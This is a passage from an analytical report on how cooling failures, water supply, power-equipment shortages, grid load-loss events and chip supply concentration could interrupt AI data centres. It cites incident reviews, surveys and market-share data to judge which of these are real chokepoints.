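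Heat caused the London failures. On 19 July 2022, the temperature in eastern England reached 40.3 °C, then a national record, and Google and Oracle shut down some services to prevent damage, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google and Oracle suffer outages in UK from record-breaking heatwave* (2022). Google Cloud's *Multiple Cloud products experiencing elevated error rates, latencies or service unavailability* (2022) reports that several redundant cooling systems failed at the same time. Engineers repaired the cooling 7 hours and 40 minutes after the first alert, but restoring most services took another 14 hours.

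Google also made the outage wider than necessary. It has three zones in London so that customers' services can keep running if one fails. Engineers meant to steer internal traffic away from the overheated zone, but accidentally steered it away from all three, and corrected the mistake about six hours later.

The two hospital data centres were supposed to back each other up, but the same heat disabled both. Computer Weekly reported that they held 371 old IT systems and that an unrelated cyberattack on a supplier in August slowed the recovery. Staff worked on paper, and one patient missed an organ transplant. According to Data Center Dynamics, the official review concluded that the incident was probably preventable. In June 2026, record heat disabled the chillers of a hospital data centre in Portsmouth, and the hospital had to move some planned appointments, according to ServerNews' *Британская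 больница Queen Alexandra объявила о критическом инциденте* (2026).

In most of these cases, spare equipment existed but shared a weakness with the equipment it was meant to replace. Data Center Frontier's *2025 Data Center Failures* says of CME that spare chillers provide limited protection if the fault lies in shared controls, pipes, power feeds or procedures. Weather can also be a shared cause of failure. Buying an eighth chiller after a failure like Microsoft's would probably not fix the problem, because standby chillers were already there but too few people were on hand to start them.

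The cases also show that services take time to recover after cooling is restored. Much of that delay came from databases and storage that had to restart in the right order. A training cluster might recover faster, because it can resume from its latest checkpoint and has no outside customers to reconnect. None of the cases involved a large training cluster, so they can't confirm this.

### What the Uptime surveys add

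Individual reviews show how cooling fails but not how often. In the 2026 survey, Donnellan and colleagues asked operators for the main cause of their most recent serious outage. Power was the main cause in 56% of answers, and cooling apparently came second with 13%. Only 85 operators answered, so 13% means about 11 outages, and sampling error alone could put the true share anywhere from about 7% to 22%.

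Power and cooling failures are also hard to separate. Both the Microsoft and the Dutch Google failures began with a voltage dip and did their damage through heat, so an operator could reasonably classify them as either. If many operators record such cases as power failures, the 13% figure understates how often a loss of cooling stops the computers.

Across all causes, 52% of the operators who gave a figure put the cost of their outage between $100,000 and $1 million, and 19% put it higher. If the Harrises' $2 billion site lasts five years, as assumed above, each idle day wastes about $1.1 million of its value, not counting repairs or lost customers. A two-day cooling failure there would cost more than most of the outages in the survey, even if it damaged nothing.

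Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk (2026) found in *Annual outage analysis 2026* that 55% of the outages reported publicly in 2025, from all causes, ended within 12 hours. The halt at CME was the only cooling failure among their ten examples of major outages that year. They write that failures at AI sites are "not yet well understood". Some large training sites were built quickly, with designs borrowed from cryptocurrency mining and relatively little redundancy, though newer ones seem to have more. Training sites may be less reliable than the survey average, but nobody yet has the data to say by how much.

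Mainali (2026) warns in *The Hidden Signals Inside a Liquid-Cooling System* that a liquid-cooling system can be about to fail even when chip temperatures are steady. As a filter clogs, the pump works harder to maintain the flow, so the temperature hardly changes until the pump reaches its limit. Operators can catch the problem earlier by monitoring flow, pressure and pump effort, but if they monitor only temperature, they may have just the ride-through time left to react.

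### Warmer water and fewer chillers

Chillers were involved in the Microsoft, CME and Dutch Google failures, so a site without them would have fewer parts that could fail. Zhang and colleagues found that sites could avoid chillers if their systems accepted water at 33 °C with cooling towers, or 49 °C with dry coolers. Nvidia's 2026 systems reportedly accept water at 45 °C. That would be enough for sites with cooling towers, but sites with dry coolers in the hottest places would still need chillers for part of the year.

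That exception matters because Donnellan and colleagues expect construction to accelerate in subtropical and desert regions. They think liquid cooling at higher temperatures will improve efficiency in the longer term, but that cooling without chillers is not yet practical in all climates. Older data centres and the air-cooled parts of new ones will also keep their chillers for years.

Warmer water can also shorten the ride-through time. If a rack tolerates water up to 45 °C and the loop normally runs at 35 °C, the permitted rise is still 10 °C and the earlier calculation holds. If the loop is at 42 °C on a hot afternoon, the permitted rise is only 3 °C, and the same 500 litres last 52 seconds. A site without chillers has fewer machines that can fail, but it depends just as much on its pumps, and it has the least time to react in hot weather, when its cooling is under the most strain.

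### Equipment and water

After most of the failures above, staff could restart or repair the equipment they had. If they had needed to replace it, the length of the outage would have depended on the supply of cooling equipment. There is little public evidence about that supply. Ordinary pumps, pipes and chillers have many buyers outside the data centre industry, but coolant distribution units and cold plates are more specialised. Vincent (2026), in *DCF Tours*, visited the Calgary operations of CoolIT, a liquid-cooling maker owned by Ecolab, and describes a move from specialised engineering to industrial production. This suggests supply is growing, but a visit to one manufacturer doesn't show how long buyers wait or how many alternatives they have.

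Donnellan and colleagues report, however, that shortages of generators, transformers and other equipment have led some owners to buy second-hand or from suppliers with no track record in data centres. They believe that such equipment has contributed to several failures. A hurried replacement for a cooling system could carry the same risk.

A closed loop recirculates its water, so the site only needs to top it up. A cooling tower consumes water, but evaporating a litre removes nearly 60 times as much heat as warming it by 10 °C. The 500 litres that lasted three minutes in the loop would therefore last almost three hours in a tower, provided the pumps and fans kept running.

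A site can store enough water to cover a short interruption. At the rates Zhang and colleagues calculated, a 5-million-litre tank would supply the cooling towers of a 100-megawatt site for between 19 hours and five and a half days. That would cover many interruptions caused by burst pipes, but the tank would not last through a year-long suspension like the one near Detroit, and it could run out during a long drought. In either case, the owner would have to find another source, switch to dry coolers or run fewer computers.

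Hale (2026) reports in *The summer heat is hitting data centers hard* that more than half of the world's data centre capacity is at risk from rising temperatures, heatwaves, drought and water stress. This figure combines different dangers. A site with dry coolers may be badly affected by a heatwave but barely affected by a drought, which is a greater threat to sites with cooling towers. Being at risk also doesn't mean an outage is likely. Better figures would need better records, and only 53% of the operators in the Uptime survey track their water use, up from 47% a year earlier.

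### Is cooling a chokepoint?

Cooling only partly meets the four tests for a chokepoint. It clearly meets the test about time, because stored cold water lasts minutes and even a quick repair takes hours. Someone with access could also interrupt it. But no small group of suppliers is known to control cooling equipment as a whole, and substitutes can arrive fairly quickly, as when CyrusOne used additional equipment to restore its cooling. A cooling failure also stops only one of a country's data centres. Heatwaves can stop several at once, but like earthquakes, they give nobody leverage.

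Water comes closer to being a chokepoint. A site with cooling towers may have a single water supplier, no quick substitute and a tank that would run out within days. The local authority can cut off the water for as long as it likes, which gives it real leverage over that site. It has very little leverage over a country's AI unless many sites depend on the same source.

All this evidence comes from accidents, which are weak evidence about deliberate damage. The security lead the Harrises interviewed expected an outage of at least six months, while most of the failures above ended within two days. Both could be right, because most of the cooling equipment survived the accidents, and the outages lasted only as long as it took to restart or repair it. If someone destroyed the equipment, the outage could last as long as it took to order, deliver and install replacements. A saboteur can also choose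 the target and the moment, whereas accidents strike whatever happens to be weak that day. After an accident, staff can usually start repairs at once without worrying that someone will undo them.

Donnellan and colleagues warn that the public record of outages favours large services whose failures people notice. A training site that lost a week of work might never appear in it. The 2026 strikes in the Gulf, where water from fire suppression added to the damage, are more direct evidence of what happens when equipment does not survive.

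Accidents are better evidence of what happens to the computers. In London, Sydney and the Netherlands, operators or automatic systems shut machines down as the halls overheated, and the reviews describe heat damage to only some components. Shutdowns should protect the machines whatever stopped the cooling, unless someone has also tampered with the sensors or the shutdown system. An attack on the cooling alone would therefore probably delay the owner's work but leave most of the accelerators, the most expensive part of the site, usable.

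## What equipment orders and grid incidents show about power

Brief dips in grid voltage set off the cooling failures in Sydney and the Netherlands, so cooling depends on a steady supply of electricity. Electricity leaves the power plant on high-voltage lines, often at 230 kilovolts or more, and transformers lower the voltage in stages on the way to the racks. Switchgear, which includes switches, circuit breakers and fuses, sits between these stages and isolates any part that fails.

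The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, describes the common designs of uninterruptible power supply (UPS) in *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. Some sites use large battery units of 2 to 5 megawatts each, and others put units of 3 to 4 kilowatts in the racks. Both usually return the load to the grid soon after the voltage recovers. A rotary UPS stores energy in a flywheel, which spins just long enough to start a diesel engine. Someone typically has to switch a site with a rotary UPS back to the grid by hand.

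### How long buyers wait

Recent figures for transformer lead times range from well over a year to up to five years. *Electrotech Moneyball*, by Benich, Stewart and Krejsa, puts the wait at well over a year, up from eight to ten weeks before 2020. The Climate Leadership Council's *Grid Supply Chain Security* (2026) gives an average of 2.5 years. The Coalition for Prosperous America's *America's AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot* puts the wait for high-power units at up to five years, compared with 24 to 30 months before 2020.

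Ten weeks and two years can't both have been the normal wait for the same product, so the ten-week figure presumably covers much smaller units. The council's current average is also no longer than the wait the Coalition calls normal before 2020. Five years is probably the worst case for the largest units.

Other equipment is scarce too. High-voltage switchgear has a lead time of several years, according to POWER Magazine's *Cracking the Power Supply Chain Code*. The Cobb County Courier's *Supply-chain delays, rising equipment prices threaten electricity grid* reports that the turbine makers Siemens Energy and GE Vernova have backlogs of several years. In *The Great Power Up*, the law firm Foley & Lardner calls the markets for gas turbines and gas engines even tighter than the one for large transformers. Adding assembly lines would not help quickly, because the forged rotors and the blades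 for the hottest part of the turbine are also scarce.

Only a third of the 12 gigawatts of US data centre capacity planned for 2026 was under construction by about April, according to Sightline Climate figures cited by the Coalition for a Prosperous America. The developer Crusoe has refurbished transformers from closed power plants to make up for the shortage of electrical equipment. Such equipment makes up less than 10% of construction costs, so data centre developers can afford to pay extra for it. The engineer Yury Dvorkin told Newsweek that utilities have to outbid these developers (Trapnell, 2026, *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*). The shortage therefore also affects households, through higher bills and less reliable power.

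### Two studies of the shortage

RAND's *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* (2026) covers three ways to power an AI data centre. Front-of-the-meter projects supply it through the public grid, behind-the-meter projects add equipment on the customer's side of the connection, and off-grid projects supply it separately, often as "bridge power" until a connection is ready. RAND assessed how weaknesses in the supply chains for critical electrical equipment affect the US grid's ability to meet AI demand by 2030. It found that procurement problems can hold back all three kinds of project, so a company can't avoid equipment delays just by leaving the grid. It also found that more than half of North America is at substantial risk of energy shortfalls within five to ten years, though data centres are only one of the causes.

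Yao and Dvorkin (2026), in *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion*, estimate that if demand grows fast, the United States will lack about 28.5% of the transformers, converters and similar devices it needs by 2030. They projected demand, including replacements for old equipment, converted it into tonnes of metal, traced where the metal comes from and calculated how much equipment manufacturers could supply. Copper becomes the first limit on supply, from 2027. Tuddenham (2026), in *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*, reports that data centres could account for up to two-thirds of the gap and that a trade disruption would raise the shortfall in transformers to 25%.

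Yao and Dvorkin used metal as a stand-in for factory output because manufacturers keep capacity figures private. Their model can't show a shortage of factory space or skilled workers, which may be why buyers are waiting. Gordon (2026), in *A Transformer Shortage Threatens the Age of Electricity*, stresses that transformers require skilled manual labour and that each utility orders its own design. Gordon expects the shortage to last through 2030 and doubts that a government reserve would help much, because a spare built for one utility may not suit another.

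The Foreign Policy Research Institute estimates that a 100-megawatt AI data centre needs 2,700 tons of copper and 150 to 200 tons of transformer steel. Yao and Dvorkin's data allow a rough check on the steel figure. At their rates, a conventional grid transformer for a 100-megawatt load contains about 103 tons of steel, and the data centre's own transformers contain about 45. The total of 148 tons is close to the institute's lower figure, although it probably includes ordinary steel as well as the magnetic kind.

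The same transformers contain only about 35 tons of copper, so nearly all of the 2,700 tons would have to be in cables and busbars, the metal bars that distribute current. The institute does say the copper is there, but this check can't confirm the amount.

### Where the equipment comes from

The Coalition for a Prosperous America campaigns for tariffs, so it has a reason to stress dependence on China. Its import figures are still useful, and they don't always support its argument:

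| Equipment | US imports in 2025 | China's share in 2020 | China's share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | $35.4 billion | 27% | 10% |
| Switchgear | $21.7 billion | 14% | 6% |
| Lithium-ion batteries | about $20 billion | 44% | 59% |

The Coalition claims that the United States increasingly turns to China for the equipment it cannot make fast enough. By value, this is true only of batteries, and even there China's share has fallen from a peak of 71% in 2023. The customs category for transformers is also broad and includes converters and other parts. Mexico supplies about 18% of that category, but 34% of the narrower group of transformers that the Climate Leadership Council counted.

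The share may not be falling for the largest transformers. The Coalition cites the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, which found that US utilities imported more than 8,000 high-power transformers from China in the first ten months of 2025, up from fewer than 1,500 in all of 2022.

The Coalition also suspects that Chinese transformers reach the United States through Vietnam. Between 2020 and 2025, China's transformer exports to Vietnam rose by $1.5 billion, and US transformer imports from Vietnam rose by almost the same amount. These national totals are consistent with rerouting, but also with a growing Vietnamese industry that sells to the United States while Vietnam buys Chinese transformers for its own grid.

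The figures for batteries are more worrying. Most large storage projects use lithium iron phosphate (LFP) cells. China makes 99% of the material for their cathodes, the positive electrodes, so even a cell assembled in the United States depends on China.

### Which Chinese parts matter most

Refusing all Chinese equipment would make the queues longer. In a May 2026 paper published by Carnegie Mellon University and the Washington think tank FDD, Benich and colleagues propose ranking components by risk instead. They consider how urgently the country needs a component, how soon the choice of supplier becomes hard to reverse, how much risk the component carries, and how much other industries would gain from making it at home.

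They think risk depends mainly on whether a part is "smart" or "dumb". A battery cell only stores energy, while the software that manages it controls when it charges and may accept commands from outside. They want the most consequential technologies kept under tight domestic control, a middle group bought from allied suppliers, and simple hardware bought worldwide with safeguards. Gordon makes a similar distinction within the transformer, between parts that can communicate remotely and plain steel cores or copper windings.

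Idaho National Laboratory's *Securing the Modern Grid* (2026) supports the concern about smart parts. It warns that digital grid equipment often has unencrypted communications and permanent remote access. It also puts China's share of production at 70 to 90% for a group of essential grid components.

The distinction between smart and dumb parts works well for threats to integrity, but poorly for availability. A plain battery cell can't receive commands, yet it may be one of the hardest parts to replace if China stops selling it. A buyer who looked only at connectivity would miss that supply risk. Benich and colleagues partly allow for this by asking about urgency and industrial advantage, and they treat batteries as a priority.

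### When a shortage becomes leverage

A supplier gains leverage from a shortage only if it is willing to withhold the goods and can bear the losses. The United States imports about 80% of its large power transformers, mostly from established partners, according to the Climate Leadership Council. Mexico is the biggest source of US transformer imports, but it sends about 95% of its transformer exports to the United States, so it would lose nearly its whole export market for transformers if it imposed an embargo.

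China has shown it is willing to withhold goods. It made 94% of the world's permanent magnets in 2024, and when it restricted exports of rare-earth magnets in 2025, shipments to the United States fell sharply and some US production lines ran short. China has no such control over the supply of finished transformers, but it makes most of the world's transformer steel, and the United States has only one domestic producer of that steel. China could try to stop foreign factories from using its steel in transformers for American buyers. It tried something similar with rare earths in October 2025, but has since paused those controls.

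Judging by the trade figures so far, China seems to be selling more large transformers to the United States. That counts against the Harrises' prediction that delivery times would grow because China kept more equipment for its own AI sites. China could still change its policy later, but buyers would be able to see the change in the import figures.

LFP batteries come closest to a chokepoint, because almost no country except China makes the cathode material at scale, and China already restricts exports of the technology. Buyers could switch to nickel-based cells, which cost more to make, or to lead-acid batteries, which already meet roughly 90% of US demand for UPS batteries. But lead-acid batteries need antimony, and China has at times banned antimony exports to the United States. As with transformers, a cut-off would mainly slow new construction.

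### When data centres leave the grid

On 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, a device that protects equipment from voltage surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Virginia. Automatic switches reconnected the line several times to test whether the fault had cleared, causing six voltage dips in 82 seconds. None lasted longer than 66 milliseconds, and the line's protection worked as designed. But the grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand, all of it from data centres that had disconnected themselves.

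NERC traced most of the loss to a control that counts voltage dips. After a set number of dips in a short time, the control moves the data centre to backup power, where it stays until someone switches it back. At the third dip, about 1,260 megawatts of load dropped off the grid and stayed off for hours.

Power plants can't reduce their output instantly when demand disappears. The surplus makes generators spin faster, which raises the grid's frequency. The voltage also rises because the lines are carrying less power. If either rises too far, it can damage equipment or cause further disconnections. In 2024 the frequency reached only 60.047 hertz, compared with the normal 60, and settled within about four minutes.

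A larger event followed on 22 July 2026, when about 3,800 megawatts of demand moved to backup power after a fault on a 230-kilovolt line (Wharton, 2026, *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*). That was nearly 4% of demand on PJM's regional grid and about 22% of demand in the utility Dominion's zone. The fault apparently occurred because badly tightened bolts let a connection overheat until a wire pulled free.

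Dominion's preliminary figures show that data centres disconnected from the grid in two waves. The first removed nearly 3,000 megawatts of demand, which raised the voltage, and the high voltage then caused about 1,100 megawatts more to disconnect. This feedback is the most worrying part of the event, because a bigger first wave could trigger a bigger second one. PJM brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes, and the data centres reconnected within half an hour.

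For the data centres, both events look like successes, since backup power took over as intended. But they also show that while data centres depend on the grid for power, the grid also depends on its largest customers not disconnecting all at once. PJM reported that Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs its operating committee, said the data centres "are too sensitive" and should have stayed connected.

A rule requiring data centres to stay connected during voltage dips would shift some risk back to their operators unless their cooling equipment can tolerate the dips. PJM compares the problem to that of early wind and solar installations, which were also set to disconnect during minor faults. If the comparison holds, changing the settings could solve much of the problem without a years-long wait for a transformer.

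### What NERC has required since

NERC has so far required very little of data centres themselves, because its existing standards don't cover them. Its May 2026 alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*, lists seven "essential actions" for grid companies, including collecting data on how each site reacts to faults, testing sites before they start, installing fault recorders and setting up direct communication with operators. Grid companies had to report their progress by 3 August, but they face no penalty for ignoring the actions.

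On 16 July, six days before the second event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to submit enforceable standards by the end of the year. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reports that the proposed standards passed NERC's final ballot in October. They cover sites of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kilovolts or more. In May, NERC had been considering thresholds of 20 megawatts and 60 kilovolts. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November.

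This first phase covers connection requirements and data. PJM expects rules to follow in 2027 on which dips a data centre must ride through. Until then, these standards would not stop the same thing from happening again.

### Generating power on site

A data centre that generates its own power can start without waiting for a grid connection, and if it runs separately from the grid, distant grid faults don't affect it. But it depends on turbines or engines, their spare parts and usually a gas pipeline, and it still needs transformers and switchgear.

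A data centre that runs on its own turbines instead of the grid also loses the grid's redundancy. Suppose a 100-megawatt site has five 25-megawatt turbines, one more than it needs, and each is out of service 5% of the time. If they fail independently, two or more will be out about 2.3% of the time, so the site will be short of power for nearly 200 hours a year. A sixth turbine cuts this to about 20 hours, but turbine manufacturers have backlogs of several years.

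A gas turbine normally relies on a continuous flow through a pipeline, whereas a diesel generator has a fuel tank beside it. If a site has one pipeline and no second fuel, the pipeline is a single point of failure, however many spare turbines the site has. A foreign supplier has little leverage over an American site because the United States produces more gas than it uses. In a country that imports its gas, a site that replaced grid power with gas turbines would depend on a foreign supplier instead of a domestic grid.

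Batteries offer a partial alternative. A site that agrees to draw less from the grid at peak times can often connect sooner, and batteries keep its computers running during those hours. But they supply power for hours rather than days, and the cheapest ones depend on Chinese materials. A site with both a grid connection and on-site generation is better protected because it can run on either, but its owner has to wait in both queues.

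## What market shares and supply interruptions show about chips

Several steps in the production of AI accelerators have only one to three important suppliers, and most of the manufacturing takes place in East Asia. Buyers of electrical transformers, by contrast, can choose among factories in several countries.

### From design to server

Nvidia designs accelerators but owns no chip factories. It sends its designs to TSMC, which spends months building up the circuits in layers on wafers, discs of silicon 30 centimetres across. Each wafer is then cut into individual chips, called dies. Advanced packaging joins the dies to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside the accelerator and feeds it data. Other firms build the finished package into a server.

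| Step | Main suppliers and shares | Where most of the work happens |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator design | Nvidia about 90% | United States |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML 100% | Netherlands |
| Contract chipmaking | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9%, SMIC 5.4% | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | South Korea |
| Advanced packaging for accelerators | Mainly TSMC | Taiwan |

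Nvidia's share comes from 财联社's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), an article by a Chinese financial news service. The chipmaking shares come from TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026), and the memory shares come from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*. Both sets measure revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

Nvidia has the most would-be replacements. AMD's data centre revenue more than doubled in a year to $6.7 billion a quarter, Google and Amazon sell chips of their own design, and about 150 start-ups are working on others. But a buyer who leaves Nvidia usually gets chips made in the same TSMC factories. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said in October 2026 that almost every AI company works with the company (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

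TSMC's share depends on what counts as the market. IDC (2026) expects TSMC to have only 44% for the year, because it also counts firms that make chips they design themselves. For advanced chips, the share is much higher. *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025), a study from the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that Taiwan has over 90% of the world's advanced capacity.

Companies other than TSMC can make advanced chips. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both had products from their 2-nanometre processes (the name no longer corresponds to any measured size) on the market before TSMC did. Those products were laptop and phone processors, though. Accelerators are harder to make because their dies are so large. If a process left one random defect per ten square centimetres, about 90% of 100-square-millimetre dies would have no defect, but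 only 45% of 800-square-millimetre dies, which are roughly the size of Nvidia's largest. Counterpoint Research's *Global Semiconductor Foundry Market Share* reports that Samsung is still mainly trying to raise the proportion of working chips from its 2-nanometre process. Customers who switched manufacturers would also have to adapt their designs to the new factory.

All these manufacturers need ASML, the only company that sells the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuit patterns. ASML relies on single suppliers for some parts, such as mirrors from the German firm Zeiss. Losing ASML would stop new factories long before it stopped existing ones, because installed machines can keep working as long as spare parts and service engineers are available.

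Packaging capacity is concentrated among buyers as well as suppliers. Hart (2026), in *TSMC's $265B Arizona Bet Reshapes Global AI Hardware Race*, estimates that Nvidia holds about 60% of the capacity for CoWoS, TSMC's method of mounting dies and memory side by side. The figure's origin is unclear, but if it is roughly right, Nvidia's rivals could be short of accelerators even while TSMC is running normally. IDC reports that some packaging orders are spilling over to other firms, so there are at least partial substitutes, though they may not suit the largest packages. TSMC already makes packages five times the area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and Wei believes no one else does.

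### How much Arizona changes

TSMC is building a second production centre near Phoenix, Arizona, where its planned investment has grown from $12 billion in 2020 to $265 billion. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) gives a planned total of 12 chip and packaging plants.

So far only one of them makes chips. It has produced 4-nanometre chips in volume since late 2024, including more than 100 million for Apple in 2026, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). Construction Owners' *TSMC expands Arizona footprint with new land purchase* estimates its output at 24,000 wafers a month, while Borecraft's *TSMC’s Arizona fab is finally profitable after $1.25B in losses* (2026) claims 90,000 to 100,000. The lower estimate is much more likely, because TSMC originally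 planned the plant for 20,000 and Borecraft drafts its articles with AI assistance. An output of 24,000 equals about 15% of the capacity TSMC was aiming for in 3-nanometre chips alone.

Accelerator wafers made in Arizona still have to be flown to Taiwan for packaging, Borecraft reports. TSMC began early work on its first Arizona packaging plant only in 2026. Until a plant outside Taiwan can package the accelerators, a blockade of the island would also hold up chips made from Arizona wafers.

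The schedule also shows how long a replacement factory takes. TSMC announced the first plant in May 2020 and took more than four years to reach volume production. The second plant's building was complete in 2025, but TSMC expects volume production only in the third quarter of 2027, because it must first install the machines and get them to produce working chips consistently. These timelines are for a company that already knows the process and can send its own engineers. Patel and colleagues report that early yields in Arizona were about four percentage points better than in Taiwan, but they note that the process was already mature and most of the early chips were small.

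Most new capacity will still be in Taiwan. *台积电法说会* (张) transcribes a TSMC investor call on which Wei announced 13 advanced chip and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six abroad. Even if the foreign plants were as large as the Taiwanese ones, they would make up about 30% of the additions.

### Measuring concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares:

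H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which sums the squares of suppliers' percentage market shares, a monopoly scores 100² = 10,000. Three suppliers with 70%, 20% and 10% score 4,900 + 400 + 100 = 5,400. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, any market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. TrendForce's market-share figures give about 5,350 for contract chipmaking, and Counterpoint's give about 3,900 for HBM, down from 4,760 a year earlier.

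The result depends heavily on how the analyst defines the market. TSMC adds about 1,900 to the index if its market share is 44%, and 8,100 if it is 90%. The index also treats suppliers as independent of each other, although one war or export law can affect several at once. Counting SK Hynix and Samsung as a single Korean supplier raises the index for HBM from 3,900 to about 7,200.

Above all, the index has no measure of time. Suppose the supplier with 70% stops for 12 months, its rivals expand from 30% to 40% of demand, and buyers have two months of stock:

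unmet demand = 12 × (1 − 0.40) − 2 = 5.2 months

Buyers would go without the equivalent of 5.2 months of normal supply. If the rivals could reach 80% instead, the gap would shrink to 0.4 months, although the index before the stoppage would be 5,400 in both cases. A three-month stoppage would leave no gap, because the stock would cover the shortfall. The calculation is slightly optimistic because it assumes the rivals expand on the first day. If they took the whole year to climb steadily from 30% to 40%, the gap would be 5.8 months.

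The same calculation gives a much worse result for Taiwan's advanced chips. If 90% of world capacity stopped for a year and everyone else raised their output by a fifth, from 10% to 12% of demand, two months of stock would still leave 8.6 months of demand unmet. Even two months may be a generous assumption. TSMC's inventory was equal to 82 days of sales in the third quarter of 2026, but much of that was presumably unfinished wafers, which would be stuck in the stopped factories.

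Neither the index nor the shortfall calculation covers a supplier that keeps delivering but alters the chips or their firmware.

### What happened when supplies stopped

Two strong earthquakes in Taiwan have disrupted chip production without forcing customers to find substitutes, because normal stocks easily cover a stoppage of a few days. On 3 April 2024, a magnitude 7.2 earthquake struck the island's east coast. TSMC told investors that more than 70% of its machines were running again within ten hours and all of them by the end of the third day. It put the loss at NT$3 billion, about $90 million. A weaker earthquake in January 2025 was closer to TSMC's plants in Tainan and cost the company NT$5.3 billion, partly because it had to scrap unfinished wafers. A fire in August 2026 at Vanguard, a smaller Taiwanese chipmaker, also did no lasting harm. It burned on the roof and spared the cleanroom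 where the chips are made, according to TrendForce's *Global Hi-Tech Industry Research Report*.

Like the cooling accidents, these events mainly showed how fast staff could restart equipment. Replacing destroyed machines would mean ordering new ones from ASML and other toolmakers.

A supplier's failure can also disrupt an undamaged chip plant. TSMC's Arizona plant buys its process gases from the industrial firm Linde, whereas its Taiwanese plants use in-house systems. Patel and colleagues describe an outage at Linde that sent impure gas into the Arizona plant and forced TSMC to scrap wafers worth millions of dollars. The plant's quarterly profit fell from $140 million to $1.4 million, though a drop that large probably had other causes too. Most of TSMC's raw material suppliers had no facilities in Arizona at the end of 2025, so the plant also relies on shipments from Asia.

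China has deliberately cut off some of the raw materials for chips. It refines nearly all the world's gallium and more than half its germanium, which manufacturers use in power electronics, radio chips and optical parts. China began requiring export licences for both in August 2023 and banned their export to the United States in December 2024. In November 2025 it suspended the ban until 27 November 2026 but kept the licence requirement. New refineries take years to build, so American buyers relied on stocks, recycling and other countries. Reuters reported in 2025 that some of the restricted minerals were reaching the United States through Thailand and Mexico, but buyers could not count on this supply if China enforced its rules more strictly.

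The dispute over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, had quicker effects. The Dutch government took powers over the company at the end of September 2025, and within days China blocked exports from Nexperia's packaging plant in Dongguan. Nexperia makes simple chips that cost a few cents each, and it sent most of its European wafers to China for packaging. Honda had to cut production within weeks. Other firms sell similar chips, but carmakers have to test a replacement before using it, and many held little stock. China began allowing exports again in November, and the Dutch government suspended its order later that month. But the company's European and Chinese halves remained in conflict, and a September 2026 headline in 郑's publication described packaging capacity in Dongguan as still recovering.

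Besides the advanced parts that most discussions of AI supply focus on, a server contains hundreds of cheap ones, and a shortage of any one of these can delay delivery. Ranking chips by price or technical difficulty would therefore understate the importance of Nexperia's.

The 2026 war with Iran threatened supplies of helium and natural gas that chip plants rely on. Before the war, Qatar produced about a third of the world's helium, which chipmakers use to cool wafers and detect leaks. It also supplied about a third of Taiwan's imported liquefied natural gas. Both leave the Gulf by ship through the Strait of Hormuz. Gas was the more urgent concern because Taiwan generates nearly half its electricity from it and normally stores less than two weeks' supply.

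TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, called the impact manageable in July and credited diversified sourcing and safety stocks, according to *TSMC is accelerating Arizona fab buildout to capitalize on AI demand* (2026). Huang had an obvious reason to reassure investors, but TSMC's revenue, which rose 12% in the second quarter and another 16% in the third, supports his claim. A serious shortage of gas or helium would almost certainly have shown up in those figures. Substitution seems to have worked because the United States, Australia and others also export gas, and because ships could still reach Taiwan, which they could not do during a blockade.

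### The memory shortage of 2026

Memory became scarce in 2026 without a disaster or an embargo. Global revenue from DRAM, the working memory in nearly all computers and the type of chip stacked to make HBM, rose 24.5% in the third quarter to more than $192 billion, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026) reports Counterpoint's estimate that revenue was up 369% on a year earlier while the quantity of memory shipped grew by only about 4%, which means nearly all the increase came from higher prices.

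AI caused much of the shortage, but demand for HBM was only part of the reason. Revenue from HBM nearly doubled, while revenue from the ordinary memory used in servers and PCs grew about sixfold. Counterpoint attributes this to the spread of AI agents, which make heavier use of ordinary processors. AI data centres now install about two GPUs per ordinary processor, down from about four, and each processor needs its own memory. The main new factories will not open until 2028, so Counterpoint expects prices to stay high through 2027.

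Large buyers have protected themselves with multi-year contracts. About half of all purchases now fall under agreements that cap prices, according to 박 (2026), in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*. That leaves phone and PC makers to compete for the rest. The shortage is a bottleneck because suppliers sell to whoever pays and no government has used it to demand concessions. The shortage could become a chokepoint if South Korea, home to two of the three HBM makers, restricted exports, but the country would lose a great deal of revenue.

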